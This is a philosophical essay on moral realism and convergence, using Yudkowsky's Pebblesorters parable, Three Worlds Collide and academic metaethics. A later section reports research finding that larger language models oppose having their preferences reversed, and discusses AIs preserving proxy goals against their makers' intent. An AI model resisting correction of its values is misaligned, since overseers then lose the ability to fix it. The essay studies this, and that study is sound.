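Another commenter wrote a sequel in which the Pebblesorters build such a machine. A brilliant young researcher proposes to extract the common core of all Pebblesorter judgements and have an AI apply it. A traditionalist objects that the Great Book already contains every ethical argument about heaps up to 1957. The researcher replies that a list is fine for old cases, but an algorithm could also settle new ones such as 300007, and provably. (The number is in fact prime.)

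A Heap Relativist then asks why anyone should privilege what Pebblesorters want. The researcher says this is a wrong question, because it assumes a magical Sorter in the sky. Even if there were one, the researcher says, the Pebblesorters would accept its piles only if their own computation approved of them. "Right" means that computation. The Relativist then asks about an imaginary alien race called humans, who would be just as happy with nine pebbles as with seven. The researcher agrees that they would, but says this doesn't matter because humans aren't right.

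The researcher builds the machine, and it rearranges everything within reach, including the Pebblesorters, into ethically optimal heaps. The Heap Relativist is the last Pebblesorter left. The story ends with the line "At that moment, it is enlightened," as the machine starts to convert the Relativist's body into a pile of 300007 pebbles.

With a few words changed, the researcher's argument would be Yudkowsky's. Any species with a fixed standard can make the same argument and say something true in its own language, so the argument can't persuade a neutral party that human values are better.

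The speech may still be true. Any species that does philosophy should be able to work out a correct theory of what moral words mean, just as it should be able to work out a correct theory of stars. The satire would be more damaging if Yudkowsky preferred human values because of his theory, but he prefers them for reasons like the child on the railway tracks.

The ending works less well as a warning to humans. One commenter on the parable pointed out that Pebblesorters value only things that aren't Pebblesorters, while humans value humans, among other things. Four days after posting the parable, Yudkowsky wrote that the Pebblesorters would gladly give their lives for a machine that sorted the galaxy for them, so a reader who is horrified for the Relativist is judging by human values.

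### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Yvain's claim about the system itself has a much more careful relative in academic philosophy, Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street's target is realism about value, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including the ones we would have after reflection. Her argument goes roughly like this:

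1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. A realist has to say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value or that it had something to do with them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most human value judgements are probably mistaken, barring an incredible coincidence.
4. If it had something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
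5. So realism doesn't fit with what we know about where human values came from.

Street thinks selection worked on unreflective tendencies, such as feeling drawn to protect one's offspring, and that these tendencies then shaped people's considered judgements. The opening premise therefore doesn't mean that genes dictate opinions. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Hardly anyone holds that altruism is a reason to punish a person, though someone could. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called on to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street argues for value contingency from lions and bonobos instead of invented aliens, much as Darwin had argued for it from hive-bees.

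Street thinks that if natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, we are like sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides steer, and who could get there only by luck. One objection is that people can think and correct their course. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, so if selection distorted all of them, the ones we use to correct the others are distorted too.

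The realist can say instead that seeing the truth about value helped our ancestors survive, as seeing predators did. Street thinks a better explanation is that ancestors who judged that they should look after their children left more descendants because they did so, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation needs no extra truths about value. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Predators are different, because any explanation of why noticing them helped our ancestors survive has to mention the predators.

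The same reasoning works for the Pebblesorters. Suppose that sexual selection gave them their passion, and that those who could recognise a prime heap found more mates. Selection would then have made them fairly good at telling which heaps are prime, but it need not have made them good at telling whether prime heaps are worth building. In a note, Street distinguishes the ability to track circumstances from the ability to link them to a response. The same distinction separates Yvain's two claims.

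One realist reply to Street, the blog post *moral lottery* (2011), considers aliens who turn out to be generally sympathetic and altruistic. It argues that we can be fairly confident they are on the right track, whatever process made them so. If they enjoyed gratuitous torture, we would find them abhorrent. The post concedes that this won't persuade anyone who already doubts human judgement. It also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who complained that Street demands the impossible by asking realists to defend their values without assuming that any of them are true. The complaint is fair, but Pebblesorters could make the same complaint in defence of their own values.

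Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a particular normative claim and supposes first that it is true and then that it is false. He argues that the realist can accept one side of the dilemma in the first case and the other side in the second, so evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already had. Even if he is right, this wouldn't give a human realist any advantage over a Pebblesorter one.

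### How the fixed-reference reading escapes, and what it costs

Yudkowsky accepts the second horn of the dilemma, on which evolution and moral truth are related. On his view, evolution shaped human judgements, and those judgements settle which standard the word "right" names. So it is no coincidence that humans think children's lives matter and that, by that standard, they do. This doesn't require evolution to have tracked moral truth.

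Street anticipated this move, which philosophers call *rigidifying*. A rigidifying theory uses our actual attitudes to pick out a standard, then applies that standard even to worlds where we have other attitudes, such as one where humans evolved to love killing. Street doesn't count such a view as genuine realism, because other creatures "could also pull the rigidifying move". They would use "good" for what their attitudes track, we would use it for what ours track, and no standard independent of both sets of attitudes would determine whose use was better. The Pebblesorter researcher in the satire makes the same move.

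The fixed-reference reading therefore escapes the dilemma the same way as Street's own antirealism, which makes truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. This needn't bother Yudkowsky much, because Street's antirealism also leaves room for mistakes. Someone who thinks it's fine to treat outsiders badly is wrong if that judgement wouldn't survive scrutiny in light of his other values. Street imagines an alien investigator who shares none of our values but arrives at her theory for the same reasons she does.

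In *Reason monolithism*, Mähringer (2023) makes a related argument about "relaxed" realists such as T. M. Scanlon, who believe in truths about reasons but reject the scientific picture behind Street's challenge. Mähringer thinks they escape her challenge, but can claim only "perspectival mind-independence" without a further assumption about the nature of reason. That term fits the fixed-reference reading well, because on that reading cruelty is wrong from the human perspective whatever anybody thinks of it, but the human perspective is not the only one.

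### Whether the replies reach the system itself

The arithmetic of 91 refutes the Heap Relativists' argument from history, but it doesn't answer Yvain, who had already granted that judgements within a system can be true or false. The reply that a contingent origin doesn't change what "right" refers to is only slightly more effective. It answers the claim that evolution has shown murder isn't really wrong, but Yvain's point was that nothing favours the standard humans ended up with over the ones they might have had.

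Yudkowsky has a stronger reply to the charge that human values are arbitrary. He says we call something arbitrary when we expect it to have a justification and it doesn't. By human standards, that describes sorting pebbles but not saving a child. Pebblesorters would apply their own notion, p-arbitrariness, to music and jokes. He wrote, "Human morality is p-arbitrary, but who cares?" So anyone who calls human values arbitrary has to say by what standard, and by the human standard the claim is false.

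Yvain could reword the charge to say that no fact outside all the standards favours any of them, but Yudkowsky agrees with that. In discussing a quarrel over how to divide a pie, he had written that the stars do not judge between the two sides. The two then differ mainly over how to describe a view they share.

A commenter called Nominull defended Yudkowsky against the charge of moral relativism. Nominull thought that calling him a moral relativist because he admits that a Pebblesorter might care about primes and not morality was like calling him a primality relativist because he admits that a human might care about morality and not primes. Yudkowsky was glad that someone understood.

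Yvain answered with an analogy from Einstein's theory of relativity. Suppose a spaceship has been travelling for five years by Earth's clocks and one year by its own. Each count is correct in its own frame of reference. Somebody could define "time" as time on Earth and say that the crew were measuring "s-years" instead. Time would no longer be relative, but only because of the definition. Yvain complained that by Yudkowsky's standards, nobody could be a relativist about anything.

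This is probably the best argument on the relativist side, and it is hard to deny that Yudkowsky's case depends partly on his choice of words. But the comparison is imperfect. The two clocks measure the same journey, and physics has a formula for converting one count into the other. No formula converts "right" into "p-right", since one is about things like children's lives and the other is about heaps, and that is some reason to use two words. None of this refutes Yvain's claim that no system is privileged from outside, but "meaningless" is the wrong word, because a standard can mean a great deal to those who hold it without any outside endorsement.

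Some readers still felt they had lost something. The commenter komponisto thought the point of morality was to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and that without it, whoever had the bigger guns or built AI first would win. But an independent moral truth wouldn't stop anyone who didn't care about it.

### Whether humans share one rule

All of this treats "the human standard" as a single thing. The commenter who found nothing in humans equivalent to the Pebblesorters' shared concern with primes ruled out even a hidden agreement, "not consciously, not unconsciously, not waiting to emerge". Another said there had never been a human At'gra'len'ley. When someone equated immorality with harm to others, a third commenter cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that many people also treat loyalty, authority and purity as moral matters, even when nobody gets hurt.

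A small change to the parable shows why this matters. Suppose half the Pebblesorters respond to primes and the other half to odd numbers. They would all accept heaps of 3, 5, 7, 23 and 29 and reject heaps of 8, so their early civilisation would look united. They might first quarrel over 9. At 91, one side would object that the number is divisible by 13, and the other wouldn't see why that was an objection. Each side would wrongly think the other had made a mistake. The satire would then work without aliens, because each half could tell the other that it simply wasn't right.

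In Yudkowsky's story, the dispute over heaps of 1957 pebbles can't have ended merely because one taste replaced another, since the losing side gave way to an argument. The case of 91 is less clear. The most educated Pebblesorters turned against heaps of 91 first, which suggests they had noticed something. But they did so as Biko's followers were losing power, which would also fit a change of taste.

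Street's evidence suggests that people across times and cultures tend to share many moral judgements, such as that they should return favours and shun those who deliberately harm them. But these tendencies are broad. Two people who both think they owe more to their own children may differ enormously about how much more. Street's dilemma depends only on the broad pattern, while Yudkowsky's argument requires something closer to a shared rule.

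One commenter thought Yudkowsky had overestimated how alike human minds are, and suggested he speak of "E-right", for Eliezer. The commenter's own "J-right" would differ from E-right, but the two would be much closer to each other than either is to p-right. Another commenter, Ghatanathoah, compared morality to health. Some people care more about diet and others about exercise, but they agree about nearly everything that makes a person ill. If human values vary only that much, killing a heretic over 15 pebbles is wrong by everyone's standard, and most moral claims have the same truth value whichever person's standard is used.

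In the remaining cases, where the versions differ, the fixed-reference reading gives no grounds for calling either side mistaken. TheOtherDave doubted that all humans run the same moral computation. If they don't, he thought, people would have to reconcile several equally valid moralities. The alternative, he noted drily, was to stop caring about humans in general and care only about the ones who agreed with him.

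## The convergence reading: a clever enough Pebblesorter would stop sorting pebbles

The fixed-reference and relativist readings both assume that Pebblesorters could exist and could keep sorting pebbles however clever they became. Some readers think this assumption is mistaken. On the *convergence reading*, sufficiently intelligent and reflective minds come to share values, so a species that could build computers would eventually question the point of sorting pebbles.

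In 2013 a commenter compared the Pebblesorters to stamp collectors, who can collect for years and then decide that it was pointless. The commenter wrote that the Pebblesorters will likewise recognise that sorting pebbles is silly if they are rational and can't think of a non-arbitrary reason for doing it. The commenter also thought that most rational agents would be able to change their values, because most would be messily designed or evolved, and that their shared rationality would then lead them to one ethical system.

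Someone replied to the commenter that humans are messily evolved too and don't seem able to change their terminal values. The commenter had pointed out that people want different things at 5, 20 and 60. Another reader thought, from childhood memories, that people's actions change while their goals stay roughly the same, and somebody asked how many five-year-olds have the goal of sitting down with a nice cup of tea. But even if terminal values do change with age, convergence also requires creatures that start with different values to end up with the same ones. A Pebblesorter whose values drifted might just come to like heaps of 8.

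A stamp collector can come to find stamps pointless because the collector also cares about friends, money and free weekends, and stamps seem less valuable in comparison. The Pebblesorters have much less to compare their heaps with. They seem to care a little about art, but not enough to spare even the finest heaps of 91.

One commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* expected any superintelligent mind to have some human values, and asked for rebuttals. The commenter argued that such a mind would have to be creative, and that creativity seems to go with the ability to get bored, so the mind would probably care about variety. It would also enjoy hard tasks more than easy ones, so it would tend to preserve complicated things like music and living creatures.

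One rebuttal is that pebble sorting needn't be boring. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, and large primes are harder to check than small ones, so a Pebblesorter tired of heaps of 7 can move on to heaps of 300007, which is roughly what happened in their history. A mind can also explore without being bored. A machine that wants only heaps has a reason to try new ways of making them only while it might still find a better one.

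Another commenter thought that knowledge might have more effect than boredom, and that Pebblesorters who came to understand primes might feel that life no longer had a point. Someone replied that they would be thrilled to be able to just calculate the answer, because the meaning of their lives is to build correct heaps, not to figure out which heaps are correct. A further reply said that humans with a box that solved every problem would end up listless because, unlike Pebblesorters, they also want to feel that they are contributing. This seems right, and it may explain much of the appeal of the convergence reading, because people who imagine themselves sorting pebbles assume that Pebblesorters would get bored as they would.

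The question came up again in February 2026 on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts. *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?* starts from the idea that things are good or bad only because somebody wants something. For example, a knife is good if you want a knife and bad if you want a cup. The post concludes that wanting, or valuing, is our only fixed terminal value and that all the others can change. It then asks whether a sentient creature could have a different fixed terminal value, such as correct heaps. Readers scored the post −3, and the writer was disappointed mainly that nobody had offered a correction.

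One might reply that a creature's goal need not be to want things, even if nothing matters to a creature that wants nothing. Someone who pulls a child off the railway tracks wants the child to live, and wouldn't be equally satisfied with a pill that replaced this desire with an easier one. If valuing were the only fixed value, the AI that made its programmer long for iron atoms would have done nothing wrong. The Pebblesorters are also less static than the post suggests, since they changed their minds about 91.

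### Saucers of mud and clasped hands

Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the 1950s, usually involving strange humans instead of aliens. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he says he just wants it. She thinks anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or he enjoys it, or he wants to have something of his own.

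Any of these answers would be a *desirability characterisation*, a description that shows what is attractive about the thing. Such a description ends the questioning. If the man finds mud pleasant, we don't need to ask why he wants something pleasant. Anscombe thought it would be "fair nonsense" for him to reply that he doesn't have to give a description because anything can be an object of desire.

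*On Desiring the Desirable*, a later paper on this passage, quotes two requirements from the book. The man must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the mud has the good feature, but the feature "must really be one of the many forms of good".

The Pebblesorters easily meet the first requirement, since they think correct heaps are the best thing there is, but the second is harder to meet. If they said that prime heaps were beautiful, as mathematicians sometimes say of primes, Anscombe would probably have to accept the answer. But if they said only that the heaps were correct, she could reply that we don't yet understand them, and perhaps that "want" is a bad translation.

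Many philosophers reject Anscombe's view. As Frey (2023) notes, they argue that people commonly do things intentionally without seeing them as good. But even if Anscombe is right, her requirements determine when we can make sense of a creature's wants, not what the creature will do. The Pebblesorters could cover a planet with heaps of 7 even if we couldn't say whether they "wanted" to.

Philippa Foot's example in "Moral Beliefs", a paper from the end of the same decade, is closer to the parable. A man thinks it is his duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, and he praises other people for doing the same. Foot asks why anyone should regard this as morality instead of some sort of game.

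Foot's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains it, compares moral goodness with pride. People can't be proud of just anything. Someone proud of growing the prize pumpkin can't intelligibly stay proud of that after learning that another person's pumpkin won. Nor does it make sense to be proud of laying one hand over the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as recovery from a stroke. Foot thought moral goodness had similar limits. Clasping hands can be a duty only if it is connected with human good or harm, and without that connection it is logically impossible to regard the practice as morally good.

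If Foot is right, pebble sorting isn't a rival morality. But Yudkowsky already agrees that the Pebblesorters are doing something other than morality, so Foot's argument supports the fixed-reference reading at least as much as the convergence reading. It also gives the man no reason to stop clasping his hands.

Another argument in Foot's early work would help the convergence reading more. She compared virtues to limbs. People depend on one another for nearly everything they want, so they all have reason to value promises and mutual respect, much as they have reason to keep their arms and legs. Pebblesorters also depend on one another, and their nuclear war presumably disrupted their sorting. But this argument would only lead them to value justice as a means to sorting pebbles.

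By 1972 Foot had also stopped believing that everyone has a reason to be moral. She compared morality with etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who don't care about good manners, but give those people no reason to follow them. Someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On this later view, a Pebblesorter could understand human morality perfectly and still rationally go back to sorting pebbles.

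### Future Tuesdays and blades of grass

The convergence reading needs a case in which a terminal value is irrational even though the person has all the facts. Parfit (1984) offers one in *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except for those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as ever. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt and that it will hurt him. Parfit calls this *Future Tuesday Indifference* and thinks it is plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to ignore it.

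Arbitrary exceptions might make an ultimate goal irrational in the same way that they count against a scientific theory, but a test that prefers simple goals would favour the Pebblesorters. Primality is one of the least arbitrary properties in mathematics and has a one-line definition, whereas a Tuesday is only a slot in a calendar. According to Yudkowsky, nobody can write out the human standard. If reflection made minds exchange complicated goals for simple ones, humans would be more likely to start sorting pebbles than Pebblesorters would be to start pursuing justice.

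Parfit's man also makes an exception he can't explain. He wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday. The Pebblesorters make no such exception to their preference for prime heaps.

Saying which concerns need a justification is harder than it looks. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly difficult to justify even the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others aren't. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, asks why Parfit needn't argue for giving pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus. Parfit thinks the difference is obvious, and nearly every human would agree, but Pebblesorters also find the difference between heaps of 7 and 8 pebbles obvious.

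John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), was more tolerant of strange aims. He describes an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a fee and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic fear of other people. But he concludes that if the man really enjoys only this and cannot be changed, a life of counting grass is good for him.

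Rawls also believed in what he called the *Aristotelian Principle*, that people generally enjoy an activity more when it is more complex and uses more of their abilities. This is close to the commenter's idea that any intelligence would get bored. But Rawls presented it as a fact about human psychology, and his definition of a person's good doesn't depend on it. The grass-counter is good at mathematics and still prefers counting grass. Rawls and Foot don't necessarily contradict each other, because counting grass could be good for this man without being anyone's duty. The same might be true of Pebblesorters and their heaps.

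Sharon Street, the philosopher behind the Darwinian dilemma, goes further in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She calls characters like these "ideally coherent eccentrics". Their values are bizarre, but they have no false beliefs or contradictions for reflection to correct. Street thinks they seem irrational mainly because people don't imagine them in enough detail.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell describes how Street fills in the details of Parfit's case. If the man's preferences change at midnight, then on Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. Street prefers an agent called Indy, whose preferences about Tuesdays are the same all week. Some odd evolutionary history has given Indy a regular psychological cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from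 it, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. This makes it seem less strange that he schedules his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell thinks this changes the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain, so perhaps he only wants to avoid suffering, as everyone does. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between a machine that will give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

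This is a good objection, and a similar one could apply to the Pebblesorters. They may make sense to readers only because readers imagine that correct heaps give them pleasure, and then pleasure might be all they want. One commenter on the parable felt "genuine horror and revulsion" at the thought of a machine making heaps of 8. But the Pebblesorters pass a version of Chappell's test. The Bikonians presumably enjoyed their heaps of 91, and later generations scattered those heaps because they were incorrect, so Pebblesorters must value correct heaps for their own sake. That makes them harder to sympathise with than Indy, but not inconsistent.

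Street's eccentrics also include an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants other people to suffer. According to Angra Mainyu, a commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Street replies by separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. Caligula can then be immoral and still have no reason to change.

If such characters are possible, it is hard to see how reasoning would lead them to share our values. People mostly reason about their values by comparing their principles with their judgements about particular cases and adjusting whichever seems less secure until the two fit. Philosophers call the result *reflective equilibrium*. This process removes inconsistencies, but the result depends on the views a person starts with. A Pebblesorter who did this would end up with more consistent views about pebbles.

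A moral realist can accept all of this. One commenter on the parable thought there might be an objective basis for morality but had never believed that every mind would be able to find it. On that view, the Pebblesorters could be wrong about what matters and stay wrong forever. The convergence reading is a prediction about what clever minds will come to want, and moral truths could exist without that prediction coming true.

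### What the machine would know and what it would want

The parable applies this prediction to the AI that the Pebblesorters are about to build. A commenter called Unknown thought the Pebblesorters were right not to worry, because a superintelligent AI would easily see that they were talking about prime numbers, even though they couldn't see it themselves. So as long as they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it wouldn't make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. Unknown also thought that any human who builds an AI that can communicate with people will give it a similar morality "without even trying".

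One reader replied that Unknown is clever enough to see that 8 is incorrect but isn't going to spend a lifetime making prime heaps, and asked why the Pebblesorters should expect anything else from their AI. Another reader agreed that a superintelligent AI would know what people want, but added, "The problem is that it might not care."

This seems to refute the general claim that knowledge brings concern, because every reader who has spotted the primes is a counterexample. Unknown's more careful claim applies only if the Pebblesorters program the AI to make correct heaps. That would be difficult, because they can't define "correct" and would have to use examples.

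Suppose the Pebblesorters show the machine every heap of up to 100 pebbles and tell it which ones are correct. It could match all their answers with a simple rule: accept 2, 3, 5 and 7, and any larger number that none of those four divides. This rule separates primes from other numbers correctly up to 120, but it wrongly accepts 121, which is 11 × 11, and 1957. A machine that came to want heaps of this kind would pass every test its makers had given it. As it grew cleverer, it would realise that they had meant the primes, but it would still want to follow its own rule.

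Another commenter rewrote the scene as a debate over whether to turn the machine on. An elder says that it will make correct heaps, because something so smart couldn't miss anything so obvious. Unknown says that primes are a very basic pattern, and that any mind powerful enough to be dangerous would find them. Unknown's argument is much better, but only because Unknown knows the rule and the rule is simple. The commenter thought that humans are in the elder's position when it comes to human morality.

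Biko's machine, which the Pebblesorters expect to give up its heaps of 91, has the same problem. It would use its present goal to decide whether to change that goal. Switching to 101 would leave hardly any heaps of 91 where there could have been a great many, so by the only standard it has, switching is a terrible idea. It might understand the arithmetic of 7 × 13 better than any Pebblesorter and still find no reason in it to stop.

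One participant in the 2013 exchange suggested that an AI would differ from a Pebblesorter because it could read its own source code and so see its values from outside. The AI might well discover that it likes 91 only because Biko did, but that discovery need not change its values, just as people who learn that evolution made them love their children don't usually stop loving them.

Another commenter, citing two papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, objected that goals have objective relations to one another and aren't all equivalent. Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources. But they would seek these as means to their goals, and he expected most of them to try to preserve those goals. If he is right, minds could converge on many methods while their terminal values stayed as different as before.

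Minds that don't follow a single goal so neatly may be easier to change. One reader wondered what would happen if the Pebblesorters built an AI to carry out their coherent extrapolated volition, as Yvain recommended. The AI might conclude that wiser Pebblesorters would find sorting pointless and adopt human morality. The reader admitted that "we would all like to think so", but found this parochial. They thought the machine would surely have to sort some pebbles, which suggested to them that the method could go badly wrong. Someone replied, "Funny, I assumed that would mean it was working well..."

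### Do cleverer language models want the same things?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer some evidence about whether cleverer minds have more similar values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 of them, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured the first one.

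From these answers they worked out how much each model valued each outcome. They treated the value of an outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The formula fitted the more capable models better. The largest ones also had fewer than 1% of circular preferences, where a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

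Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' lists of values. The lists became substantially more alike as the models became more capable, and this held across different model families. They call this "utility convergence", which sounds like what the Pebblesorters hoped for.

But these models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is why they converge. If two students copy from the same book, their copies will become more alike as they copy more carefully, even if the book is wrong. The Pebblesorters' evidence from their own history has the same weakness. A better test would be to train models on writings with very different values and see whether the models' values converged as they became more capable.

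The method also has limits. Allowing only "A" or "B" as answers left no way to record that a model had no preference, and a model's choices in a questionnaire may differ from its behavior elsewhere. The values that emerged weren't obviously wise either. In its answers, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

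Two other results count against the convergence reading. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to have the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to situations that weren't in the training. So changing what a model prefers doesn't require making it cleverer first. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. The larger models were more opposed to these futures, especially when the preference was strong. The models were only answering questions, and the researchers don't claim that they actively resist being changed, but Biko's machine would presumably have given the same answer.

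## The readers who sided with the Superhappies

A mind that uses its present values to judge a proposed change will usually reject it, as Biko's machine would have. In the True Ending of *Three Worlds Collide*, the crew believes that losing pain would mean losing humanity, and kills fifteen billion people to prevent it. But many readers, who were presumably also judging by human values, wanted the crew to accept the change. If "right" refers to one standard that all humans share, either those readers or the crew misjudged what it requires.

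### What the readers wrote

Under the True Ending, one commenter wrote, "I think I'd rather have agreed to the Superhappies' deal." Another asked what was so objectionable about it, since humans would have to eat infants that had never been conscious but would feel no disgust, and would get better sex and new emotions in return. Someone who had begun to doubt the Superhappies still wanted "untranslatable 2". Another reader told Yudkowsky that the modification didn't seem nearly bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people.

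Even one of the commenters who worked out the Huygens solution before Yudkowsky posted it wasn't sure about using it, and was "not entirely opposed" to the Superhappies' proposal.

Yudkowsky wrote that the Superhappies were as nice as aliens could be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values", so nice that some of his readers "find themselves agreeing with their arguments". He wondered how that would turn out in real life.

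Other readers thought the crew was right. One said that humans have rarely surrendered to genocidal conquerors without a fight, even when they had no hope of winning. A few preferred the Babyeaters to the Superhappies. A later commenter reminded them how much pain the Babyeaters live with. If each adult eats about ten children a year and each child takes a month to die, about 0.8 children are dying for every adult at any moment, so nearly half the species is dying.

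*Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the storytelling wiki All The Tropes, calls the preference for the Normal Ending one of the most common reactions to the novella, but nobody seems to have polled readers. The comment threads are evidence that the preference wasn't rare, but not that most readers shared it, because the commenters selected themselves and people who dislike an ending may be more likely to write about it.

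### The case for accepting

David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants roughly what the Superhappies want. His online book *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) argues that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, a position known as *abolitionism*. Pearce thinks suffering is bad because of how it feels, so it is bad for any creature that feels it, including wild animals.

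Pain is useful because it makes people take their hands off hot stoves. Pearce would keep this warning but change how it feels, by raising the whole range of human moods until even the worst moments were pleasant. A burnt hand would still cause a sharp drop in wellbeing, but the person would stay well above misery. He doesn't want everyone to feel the same maximum pleasure all the time, because they would then have no reason to do anything.

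All The Tropes also points out that the Superhappies have friends, make discoveries and came to the nova out of curiosity. This sets them apart from "wireheads", creatures that do nothing except stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, which readers may take them for. In *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a later discussion of the offer, one reader found it odd that Yudkowsky had made them so much like a desirable future for humanity.

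The commenter Julian Morrison thought that only the Superhappies lost anything in the True Ending, since they could still rescue the Babyeaters' children. Another commenter replied that Morrison had forgotten the human children, who will go on suffering before they are old enough to have any philosophy about it. (Somebody else mentioned the population of Huygens.)

The deaths at Huygens are the other half of the case. Suppose there are *N* humans in all, and losing pain is some fraction *f* as bad as dying. On a simple tally, refusing the offer is better only if

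*N* × *f* > 15 billion

If *N* is 150 billion, losing pain has to be more than a tenth as bad as death to justify refusal. The commenter Grant pointed out that there could be 15 trillion humans, in which case anything over a thousandth would be enough. The novella doesn't give the number. Counting later generations makes *N* much larger, which strengthens the case for refusal if the change is even slightly bad. If the change is an improvement, *f* is negative and a larger *N* makes refusal worse.

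One reader rejected this kind of tally because doing something bad to twice as many people seemed less than twice as bad, and the total badness might never pass a certain limit. If so, altering any number of people might be less bad than killing the population of Huygens.

Some readers also doubted that the deaths would bring lasting safety, because the Superhappies might find another route. Yudkowsky answered that, given how the starlines work, humans and the Superhappies would almost certainly never meet again. One commenter would have taken the deal partly to get the Superhappies' technology, in case the next alien species was less friendly.

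### Whether the present amount of pain is the right one

Several readers suspected that the refusers were just attached to what they were used to. One commenter thought *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the way things already are, explained at least part of people's wish to stay human. The commenter pointed out that a person changes a great deal between the ages of 5 and 25 anyway.

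Yudkowsky himself wrote that the Superhappies, unlike humans, lack "status quo bias (keeping your current self intact)" and have no particular attachment to individual choice. He called both human "complications", which leaves it unclear whether they are mistakes or part of what humans value. Another commenter noticed the same problem and expected the line between bias and value never to be clear.

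In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to look for the bias. They consider a safe and affordable technology that makes people more intelligent. If someone thinks this would be bad, the test is to ask whether making people less intelligent would be good. Someone who objects to both changes has to explain why the present level is about right. LessWrong's *Reversal test* explains that a quantity like this can take many values, few of which can be the best, so it would be surprising if the actual value were one of the best.

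The test is awkward for the crew. Hardly anyone thinks humans should feel twice as much pain. Natural selection set the present amount by favouring whatever helped people survive and have children, even if it made them miserable. So a person who also objects to feeling less pain needs to explain why the amount should stay as it is.

Bostrom and Ord's second version starts with a threat to the status quo. Suppose a chemical in the air is about to double everyone's sensitivity to pain, and doctors cancel the effect with a permanent gene therapy that halves it. Fifty years later the chemical disappears, and people feel half as much pain as their grandparents did. Few would want another therapy to restore the old sensitivity. But then it is hard to see why they should have objected to the first therapy if there had never been a chemical.

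Both versions support having less pain, but the Superhappies insist on none. A person can think a soup has too much salt without wanting it to have none. Bostrom and Ord also accept that people can often meet the challenge, for example by showing that the change would be risky, and letting aliens redesign the human brain is certainly risky. The test is least useful for the question of eating infants, because humans don't already eat them, so there is no current amount to raise or lower.

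### The case for refusing

The Superhappies don't give humanity a choice. "SH plan is not a compromise, but an order," one reader wrote. The reader thought that such powerful aliens could get humans to agree to anything, by argument, trickery or force, so their reasonable manner was no evidence of their intentions. This objection doesn't settle whether the terms were fair, since even generous terms can be imposed on people who don't want them.

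To get round this, one commenter on the fifth part suggested that the Superhappies switch off everyone's pain by default and let people switch it back on. Human children would no longer suffer for a philosophy they had never heard of, and adults who valued pain could still have it. If this is acceptable and the original offer isn't, the main problem with the original offer is that it is compulsory.

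But consent also counts against the True Ending. Nobody asks the fifteen billion people at Huygens whether they would rather die than lose their pain, and the one official who objects is stunned by her own Confessor. Anyone who rejects the deal over consent has to explain why altering people without asking is worse than killing them without asking. Grant answered that many people might kill themselves rather than be altered, perhaps more than died at Huygens.

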